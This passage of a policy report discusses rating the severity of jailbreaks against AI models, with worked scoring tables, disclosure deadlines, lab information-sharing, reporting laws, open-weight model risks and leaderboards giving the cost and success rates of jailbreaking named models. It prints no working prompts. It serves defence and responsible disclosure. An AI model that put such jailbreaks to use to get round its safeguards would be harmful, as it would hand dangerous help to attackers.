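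In the longer term, the two authors want an independent clearinghouse where a researcher would submit a jailbreak once. It would check who the researcher was, grade the jailbreak against a standard rubric, and notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The labs would then have a limited period to fix the jailbreak before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often researchers found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. CNAS also proposes collecting reports of jailbreak incidents centrally, but through the US government.

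Other researchers have already designed part of this system. In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors made proposals for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Piao and colleagues summarize these as standardized reporting, legal protections and "supply-chain relays", which would pass a report on to other companies that the flaw affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which organisations subscribe to tags. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

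In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into an open-source reporting tool. They first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only 3 let reporters stay anonymous, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

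A reporter using FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. These answers determine which other questions appear. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to their choice of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. A collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers, and a clearinghouse that graded jailbreaks would have to hold such a collection at least temporarily.

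The tool is too new for anyone to know whether it speeds up repairs. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Forum, but labs can still ignore what the tool sends them.

The survey also found that only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. A lab needs that information to score discoverability for a severity rating under the July draft, so most forms would need another question.

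### What a shared score would settle

If a researcher and a lab agree on a jailbreak's severity, they can use it as a starting point for negotiating a disclosure deadline. The July draft has no disclosure deadlines, so the labs or the Forum would have to add them. A high level is a reason for the lab to act faster and for the researcher to be more careful about publishing, so it makes sense to set one date for the lab's response and another for publication. For a CJS-4, the lab might have three days to put a temporary block in place, while the researcher waits 90 days to publish. For a CJS-1, both dates might be a month away.

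When a jailbreak affects several labs, they should all work to a single publication date, based on the highest score, because the same technique can score differently on each model. If a jailbreak gets expert-level exploits from one lab's model but only tutorial material from another's, the second lab could rate it CJS-0 and accept immediate publication, which would expose the first lab's model.

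A shared scale would also give researchers better grounds for contesting a lab's dismissal of their report. If the lab scored capability gain at 0 because it believed a weaker model could do the same work, the researcher could give that model the same tasks and send the lab the results.

Using the ratings would probably narrow disputes over severity but not end them. Software companies already have a standard severity score, CVSS, yet Piao and colleagues cite research in which people who report software flaws still complain about such disputes. The July draft would not have helped Barton-Cooper in October 2025, because it covers only cyberattacks and the report to xAI concerned a chemical weapon.

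### Legal risk and the duty to act

A severity rating gives a researcher no legal protection. Researchers need a safe harbour for that, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that didn't mention them. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these clauses may not cover jailbreaks, because labs often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes and forbid users to seek harmful outputs.

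Scoring a jailbreak could increase the researcher's legal risk. Measuring breadth requires trying the technique on additional harmful tasks. Measuring capability gain requires obtaining the dangerous output and then requesting the same thing from other companies' models, each with its own terms of use. A researcher who scores a jailbreak carefully may therefore break more rules than one who sends the lab a single screenshot. A lab that asks researchers for scores should extend its safe harbour to the testing needed to produce them.

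The rating doesn't oblige a lab to act. The Forum sets no penalty for members that ignore its recommendations, and xAI was not a member in June 2026. A high score could make a lab less willing to reply to a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. An email confirming that a jailbreak is a CJS-4 would be such a record. If an outside body did the scoring, the record would exist whether or not the lab replied, so ignoring the report would protect the lab less.

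### When publication raises the score

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its rating under Anthropic's July draft because the jailbreak becomes easier to discover, whereas publishing a software flaw doesn't change its CVSS base score. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponization. The table uses the same illustrative point bands as before and an assumed maximum of 4 for discoverability.

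| What the researcher has published | Discoverability | Total | Illustrative level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 | CJS-2 |
| A general description | 1 | 8 | CJS-2 |
| The working prompt | 4 | 11 | CJS-3 |

The general description scores 1, assuming it gives a good red team enough of a hint to find the technique within weeks.

A lab could use the ratings to argue for longer secrecy. It could tell the researcher that publishing the prompt would turn a medium-severity problem into a high-severity one, which on an exponential scale is several times worse. This is true while the jailbreak still works and attackers don't have it. But a lab that never fixed the jailbreak could keep making the same argument indefinitely. The draft also lets reviewers raise the level of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix, which would strengthen the lab's case for secrecy in the cases where secrecy is likely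 to last longest.

The argument also depends on a confidential jailbreak staying confidential. If there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker independently finds the technique, the chance that one has found it is 47% after six months and 72% after a year. In one case, someone else independently developed a jailbreak similar to Barton-Cooper's and posted it publicly.

A deadline rule could deal with most of this. The deadline for publication should run from the day of the report, whether or not the lab has replied or finished a fix. The lab should also base how quickly it acts on the score the jailbreak would have if the prompt became public. In the example, the lab would treat the jailbreak as a CJS-3 from the start and could no longer use secrecy to justify a slower repair.

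When the date arrives, the researcher could publish the four scores, the names of the affected models, a general description and a record of how each lab responded. In the example, publishing these would leave the level at CJS-2. The prompt would stay private at least until the labs had blocked it. The public could then see that a lab had left a serious jailbreak open, without attackers being told how to use it. This is close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for NDAs.

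A lab that needed more time could ask for an extension, but somebody outside the lab should decide whether to grant it. That person should check whether other researchers have reported the same technique and whether it appears in the lab's usage records. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, keeping it secret mainly leaves other labs and the public uninformed, so the disclosure date should be earlier.

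The hardest case is a jailbreak that also works on a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version, but can't change the copies that people already have. A researcher who waited for a complete fix would never publish. Instead, the researcher would have to publish a general description of the jailbreak on a fixed date, and might have to keep the prompt private for as long as people used the old copies.

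## What could the ratings let labs tell each other and governments?

A lab that finds a jailbreak could use a shared rating to show other labs how urgently to test it on their own models, and to explain to a government why one jailbreak is an emergency and another isn't. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks through a private channel, though they have published little about how well it works.

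### The 2025 sharing agreement

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks; threats, such as evidence about who is trying to steal or manipulate a model; and worrying capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at developing biological weapons. Only members could take part at that stage.

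The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A lab that receives a jailbreak may use it to strengthen its safeguards, design tests, look for the same weakness in its own systems, or generate training data that closes a known gap. The list doesn't include publishing the information or passing it to a government, so a lab would presumably need the sender's consent to do either.

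Members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop test datasets for dual-use prompts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no examples and didn't say how many jailbreaks were shared. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors. Both accounts could be true because the exchanges are confidential, but outsiders can't tell how often they happen.

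The agreement was more than a year old when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and both Amazon and Anthropic had signed it. It is unclear whether Amazon used the Forum's channel. Labs can share techniques through the channel, but nothing the Forum has published about it mentions a severity scale or a deadline for sharing. Members could now add both, for instance by agreeing to share every suspected CJS-3 or CJS-4 jailbreak within two days.

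### Why labs share jailbreaks and why they hold back

The main reason to share is that the same technique can work on several companies' models. A lab that quietly fixes its own model may only send attackers to a competitor's. The subtitle of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes frontier AI as only as safe as its weakest model. With the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already run, so labs can evidently learn about both attacks and fixes from each other.

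Competition law gives labs a reason to be cautious about what they tell each other. Regulators are wary of rivals exchanging confidential information, because it can help them coordinate prices or product launches. Sharing a jailbreak prompt seems harmless in this respect, but telling a rival that a release will be delayed until there is a fix may not be. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance, but in testimony to Congress in June, its executive director, Meserole, called for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

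Trade secrets are another obstacle. A report is most useful when it explains which safeguard failed and why, but those details could teach a competitor a good deal about how the sender's classifiers work. Sharing a jailbreak also creates more places it can leak from. If six companies each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a shared collection of jailbreaks in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%.

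Labs are probably also embarrassed to tell competitors about their own failures. They seem keener to share when they all stand to gain. *AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post that relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation, in which a rival trains its model on their models' outputs.

Ratings could make it slightly easier for labs to share information about jailbreaks without revealing trade secrets. A lab could first send only the four scores and the name of the affected model, which reveal much less than a full report, and send the details only if a recipient confirmed that it needed them.

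### One technique, four labs

Suppose Lab A finds a jailbreak that gets its model to write working exploits, and shares it with Labs B, C and D. Lab B's model is as capable as Lab A's, but a stricter classifier stops the technique on most tasks and makes it unreliable on the rest. The technique works every time on Lab C's model, but that model is weaker and writes nothing that free tools can't. The technique fails on Lab D's model. The table assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and uses the same illustrative point bands as before.

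| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 | technique fails |
| Breadth | 3 | 1 | no score needed | – |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 1 | no score needed | – |
| Discoverability | 1 | 1 | no score needed | – |
| Total | 11 | 7 | scoring stops | – |
| Illustrative level | CJS-3 | CJS-2 | CJS-0 | no rating |

Only the discoverability score carries over directly from one lab to another, because all four labs are dealing with the same technique. If the technique leaks from any of them, they all have to raise that score. Each lab has to rescore breadth and ease of weaponization, which depend on its own safeguards, and capability gain, which depends on what its own model can do.

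Other labs can still reuse much of the work behind the capability gain score. Free tools and weaker models have the same capabilities whichever lab tests them, so Lab A can send its comparison results along with the jailbreak. Suppose Lab A ran 20 tasks on its own model and on five alternatives, for a total of 120 runs, 100 of them on the alternatives. Four labs each doing this separately would need 480 runs. If they shared Lab A's 100 comparison runs, each lab would only have to run the 20 tasks on its own model, and the total would fall to 180.

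The labs also have to leave each other's jailbroken models out of that comparison, or Labs A and B could each cite the other's model to justify a CJS-0 rating.

Lab C's CJS-0 rating is correct for its current model but could rise if the lab releases a stronger model with the same safeguards. The score for capability gain might then be 3. With 4 for breadth, 3 for ease and 1 for discoverability, the total would be 11 and the rating would be CJS-3, even though nobody had improved the jailbreak. Lab C should therefore keep the report and retest the jailbreak before each release.

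### What a shared record should contain

Lab A's level tells the other labs how urgently to start testing and little else. A useful record would also include:

- the exact model and version, the safeguards that were running, and the date of the test;
- the four scores, who gave them, and which version of the framework they used;
- the tasks, with the number of attempts and successes on each;
- the tools and models in the baseline, with their results;
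- any evidence that attackers are using the technique, and which usage records the lab searched;
- the fixes each lab has tried, and the variations that still get through;
- who may see the record, and any publication date agreed with the person who found the jailbreak.

The evidence of use belongs in the record because the four scores leave it out. The prompt could stay in a separate, more restricted file, since many people who need to know how serious a jailbreak is don't need to be able to use it. Failures such as Lab D's are also worth recording, because they may help the other labs find a defence that works.

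### The CNAS proposals

CNAS published its recommendations on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its own scale. It wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) to meet model developers every month and review whether attackers or defenders are ahead. They would also run a standing process for jailbreak reports. For each report, the agencies would reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, test it on models across the industry, assess its severity, inform the rest of the government and authorize public disclosure.

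The severity assessment would use four axes, three of which resemble axes in the July draft.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest axis in the July draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one domain, or several domains | Breadth |
| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or long autonomous tasks | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the output is, and whether it is available elsewhere | Capability gain |
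| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that lasts for one answer may give an attacker a piece of code, while one that lasts through hours of autonomous work could let the model carry out much of the attack. But CNAS doesn't explain how to combine the four axes into a severity level, so two agencies could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall severity.

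The government would then match its response to the severity. CNAS lists patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, restricting access to users with verified identities and, at the extreme, cutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) likewise calls for intermediate options after the Fable 5 shutdown.

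Government testing would address a weakness of industry scoring, because no lab can easily test a jailbreak on all its competitors' models. But labs might hesitate to give working jailbreaks to the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence. Researchers may also dislike needing the government's permission to publish, especially when it has been slow to respond.

Neither the US nor the UK government has announced a formal role in the Forum's ratings. CAISI tested Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, and the UK AI Security Institute finds jailbreaks of new models, but neither is known to score jailbreaks on the Forum's scale. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US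 Congress AI focus* (2026) reports that officials gave a handful of companies the broad outline and that a non-profit sued to obtain the document. Until the framework is public, outsiders can't tell whether it covers jailbreak severity.

### What labs have to report by law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for the worst infrastructure disruptions to 15 days for some other harms.

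California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law's definition of such an incident covers catastrophic harm, some thefts of model weights, some losses of control, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. It doesn't list jailbreaks, but it could cover harm caused by using one.

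Both laws are older than the July draft, and neither refers to a jailbreak severity level. No other law in force appears to either. The research non-profit METR (2025) drew on the EU code and SB 53 for a template that developers can adapt for their own safety frameworks. An earlier version of METR's template includes reporting deadlines "based on incident severity", but an incident's severity is different from a jailbreak's. A CJS-4 jailbreak that nobody has used may not be reportable at all, while a CJS-0 might be if a criminal used it in an attack that killed someone.

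A bill before Congress comes closer to covering jailbreaks that have not yet caused harm, because three of its four reporting triggers don't require any. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes mandatory reports to the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under a rival federal draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

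The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models. It defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Deciding whether a jailbroken model contributes materially would probably require much the same comparison as scoring capability gain, so a lab could use its rating as evidence.

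Lawmakers could go further and require labs to report every CJS-4. This rule would be simple, but it would give labs a strong reason to rate a jailbreak CJS-3 instead. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in voluntary exchanges exposes them to reporting duties. It considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and less serious incidents. A safer rule might require labs to report any jailbreak that could plausibly be a CJS-4, based on provisional scores, and protect them from penalties if the final score differed.

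### Who should set the levels

The best argument for letting industry set the levels is that labs have the jailbreaks, the models and the usage records, and can revise a scale quickly. Capability gain depends on a baseline that can change within weeks, and a regulator that had to consult on every revision would struggle to keep up. An industry scale can also apply in several countries at once, while a British or European agency might be reluctant to adopt levels set in Washington.

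The best case for government-set levels is that companies shouldn't decide how dangerous their own products are. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, made this argument to Senate leaders in September, asking for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". A government can also compel a lab to provide access and punish it for hiding a problem, neither of which the Forum can do.

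*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy document that names no author, proposes a detailed version of this approach. It would have the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check that each AI model's safeguards matched its risk.

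These hazard levels would rate models, while the July draft rates jailbreaks, so a government could use both. The hazard level would determine how strong a model's safeguards must be, and a high jailbreak rating would be evidence that they had failed. Hazard levels would also be better for tracking danger over time because they would be based on what a model can do, so they wouldn't fall when free tools caught up, as jailbreak ratings would.

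Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) combines the two approaches. Microsoft wants governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release, building on existing industry standards but keeping authority over the requirements and the important decisions. It would separate mandatory reporting of critical incidents from protected sharing of vulnerabilities and near misses, and have countries agree on common fields for incident information. Microsoft has an interest in this arrangement because it helped draft the July proposal and belongs to the Forum, whose standards governments might adopt.

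For jailbreaks, it seems sensible for labs to maintain the scale and do the first scoring, and for a government agency to decide which levels require a report and rescore a sample of jailbreaks itself. The agency might know from intelligence what criminal groups and foreign states can already do, which would give it a better baseline than any lab has. It often couldn't share that intelligence, though, so a lab might have no way to check the agency's reason for changing a score.

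## How has the first version been received, and whom does it leave out?

The November framework seems to have drawn almost no public response. Ferreira covered it for Tom's Hardware on 10 November, but no security researcher, AI safety group, government official or company outside the Forum appears to have commented on it in the weeks that followed. No member appears to have announced that it uses the ratings, though OpenAI said in September, two months before the release, that it was working with industry partners on a common rating.

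The silence is weak evidence of whether the framework is any good. Few people read a scoring standard closely until somebody uses it in a dispute, and the Forum's had been out for less than a month by early December. People will probably form opinions when a lab publishes a low rating for a jailbreak and the person who found it disagrees.

### What critics said about the July draft

Anthropic's July draft got more attention than the Forum's version, and some of the objections to the draft probably apply to both. Resilient Cyber was broadly favourable and urged security practitioners to follow the proposal closely. Its concern that AI companies would own the scale still applies, because the Forum's members fund and oversee it.

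Two other criticisms from the same summer concern the labs' general conduct. A published scale would partly address Gleave's complaint that labs dispute the severity of reported vulnerabilities, but not the complaint that labs set their own schedules for fixing them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that their safety frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. By those standards, the July draft does well on numbers, but it has no outside auditor and doesn't specify who decides a disputed score.

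Anthropic invited comments on its draft, but neither it nor the Forum appears to have published a reply to any of these criticisms. The Forum may have addressed some of them in the November text.

### Which harms the ratings cover

It is unclear whether the November framework rates jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons. The July draft does not, and the general wording of Ferreira's headline is only weak evidence that the Forum widened the scope. The Forum does have a reason to widen it, since it says its information-sharing covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as advanced cyber threats. On its website, the Forum adds some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour to that list when it explains how developers should assess new models.

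If the Forum kept the narrower scope, its scale wouldn't apply to the biological jailbreaks for which OpenAI and Anthropic pay their largest jailbreak bounties.

New examples alone would not be enough to extend the July draft to biology. Reviewers cannot responsibly check instructions for a pathogen by following them, the way they can check an exploit by running it against a test machine. The score for capability gain would therefore depend on experts' opinions of how much the text would help, and experts may disagree considerably.

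Breadth would also need a new definition. In hacking, a technique that works on only one vulnerability is usually a limited problem, and the draft scores it 0. But a jailbreak that gave expert help with a single pathogen might be one of the worst ever found. If it scored 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, it would total 6, a CJS-2 on the illustrative bands used earlier. A reviewer could raise the level, but the scale fits poorly if its most important cases need an override.

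The harm also lasts longer. A software exploit loses value as customers install the patch, but instructions for a weapon could stay useful for decades. The Forum could write a separate scale for each kind of harm, but labs would then need to know whether the top level for hacking is as serious as the top level for biology, because the same managers will often have to choose between the two.

### Developers outside the Forum

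The Forum's six members in June 2026 did not include xAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Any of the three could use a published scale, and outside researchers could use it to rate jailbreaks of their models. But a rating is only useful to a lab that knows about the jailbreak, and non-members are less likely to know because the Forum opened its private sharing channel only to members. Outside that channel, many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell just one developer when many others are affected, as *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out.

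Developers outside the Forum may also prefer another group's guidelines. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which is much larger than the Forum, proposed its SAFE guidelines in August, when it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). It is unclear whether SAFE grades jailbreaks. If it grades them on a different scale from the Forum's, a researcher whose technique worked on models from both groups would have to score it twice, and the two groups could disagree about how urgent it was.

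Legal requirements may influence non-members more than the Forum can. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI, a non-member, and four Forum members published fuller safety frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached.

### Models that nobody can recall

The ratings are hardest to apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Later fixes don't reach copies people have already downloaded.

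FAR.AI tested two of these models in 2026. Its *Security Stress Test*, published that May, found that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek could have blocked that jailbreak before releasing the new model but evidently didn't.

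The second test, published on 9 November, shows that ordinary refusals can be a misleading sign of how well a model resists jailbreaks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when they used a single reusable jailbreak. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

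The July draft does not make clear how to rate the DeepSeek jailbreak. It was public, easy to use and broad, so it would score high on three axes. Capability gain is harder to score. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, so one could argue that the jailbreak adds nothing and deserves a CJS-0. By that argument, jailbreaks of the least protected models would always get the lowest ratings. It seems better to compare the jailbroken model with the other tools attackers have, excluding copies of the model with its safeguards removed. The rating would then at least show how much danger the release had added.

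For jailbreaks of other companies' models, though, reviewers should treat everything an open-weight model can do with its safeguards removed as already available. That may soon affect ratings of Claude jailbreaks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5. A jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking ability would plausibly have scored 4 for capability gain in June. After Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, a reviewer would have had to score it much lower.

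AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in offensive cyber tasks, and its latest results suggest that the gap is roughly the same. If it stays that way, a top score for capability gain in hacking will often last less than a year, even if the lab never fixes the jailbreak.

Reviewers would still have to compare the models task by task. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. A Fable 5 jailbreak that produced exploits might therefore still offer some capability gain over Kimi, unless people who download Kimi can train the ability back in.

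Moonshot's approach also shows that a rating could be most useful to an open-weight developer before release. A developer that found a CJS-4 jailbreak in testing could remove the dangerous ability, strengthen the safeguards or keep the weights private. Removing the ability is the most robust option, since a jailbreak can't extract an ability that the model doesn't have. After release, a rating mainly helps others. Cloud companies that host the model could put their own classifiers around it, and likely victims could strengthen their defences.

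### How hard each model is to jailbreak

FAR.AI's security leaderboard, launched in July, measures the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak, not how severe the jailbreak is. FAR.AI broke jailbreaks down into their components and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them into many different attacks. It then tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts requesting help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

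Grok 4.5 was the weakest model. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developing an attack that worked on it in every area cost $58, and a cyber jailbreak cost $24. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok.

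Forum membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Google, a founding member, did much worse than Anthropic and OpenAI, and its results were closer to those of xAI, a non-member.

The prices are for a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI says expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models. It also held back some attacks, so a model that passed may still be vulnerable to others. All four models now have successors, and the newest results come from different tests. Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse covers 54 models. For Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan estimates a 6.2% chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons. That figure can't be converted into a FAR.AI price, because Gray Swan counts individual successes and FAR.AI looks for a technique that works on most requests.

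Other organisations measure resistance differently. Davies measured how long experts need to develop a jailbreak. For some models this rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the institute eventually jailbroke every model it tested. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score in normal use and its score under attack. In February, MLCommons (2026) introduced a method that starts from a classification of attacks, to make results easier to reproduce. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, launched on 1 December, that also measures whether a model still answers harmless requests.

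| Measure | What it reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI leaderboard | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Depends on FAR.AI's toolkit |
| Gray Swan tracker | Chance that one attempt succeeds | A success may not be repeatable |
| Davies | Expert time needed to develop a jailbreak | Depends on which experts try |
| MLCommons | Drop in safety score under attack | A model without safeguards has nothing to lose |
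| Artificial Analysis index | Balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | One number combines two different problems |

The weakness of the MLCommons measure is that the gap only makes sense alongside the normal safety score. By FAR.AI's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusal rate fell from 99.7% to as little as 0.6%, a gap of about 99 points. A model that helped with every harmful request from the start would have a gap of zero.

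### Why the two kinds of measure can disagree

The Forum's scheme rates jailbreaks, but Ferreira's headline calls it a rating system "for new AI models", which is easy to misread as meaning that it rates the models themselves. A severity rating describes how much damage one known jailbreak could do, while a resistance score describes how hard it is to find any jailbreak that works. A lab can do well on one and badly on the other, as the two invented labs below show.

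| | Lab E | Lab F |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | $200,000 | $25 |
| Universal jailbreaks found in a year | 1 | 400 |
| What the jailbroken model offers | Expert hacking help that no other tool can match | The same help as free tools |
| Severity scores | 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10 | Capability gain of 0, so scoring stops |
| Illustrative level | CJS-3 | CJS-0 |

Lab E has excellent safeguards around a dangerous model, and Lab F has almost none around a weak one. Someone who compared only severity ratings would conclude that Lab F was safer, and for hacking this year they would be right. But if Lab F's next model were as capable as Lab E's, its safeguards would be useless, and its customers would have had no warning from its earlier CJS-0 ratings.

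Davies found little sign that more capable models resist jailbreaks better, so greater capability alone seems unlikely to solve Lab F's problem. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models (an R² of 0.097), and Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering investment.

Counting a lab's serious jailbreaks would be just as misleading, because the count depends on how hard people look for them. A lab that paid large bounties and invited outside testers would find more CJS-3 jailbreaks than a lab that ignored reports, so ranking labs by the count would penalize the lab that looked harder.

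The two kinds of measure would be more useful together. FAR.AI or a government tester could report the cost of the cheapest jailbreak it found at each severity level. For Lab E, the report would list $200,000 at CJS-3. For Lab F, it would list $25 at CJS-0 and no jailbreaks at the higher levels. If Lab F released a stronger model without improving its safeguards, a CJS-3 jailbreak might suddenly cost only $25, and readers could see the change in the figures.

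FAR.AI's prices could also help reviewers score discoverability, which otherwise depends largely on guessing what attackers know. A technique that an automated toolkit finds for $24 is easy to discover, even if no one has posted it online.
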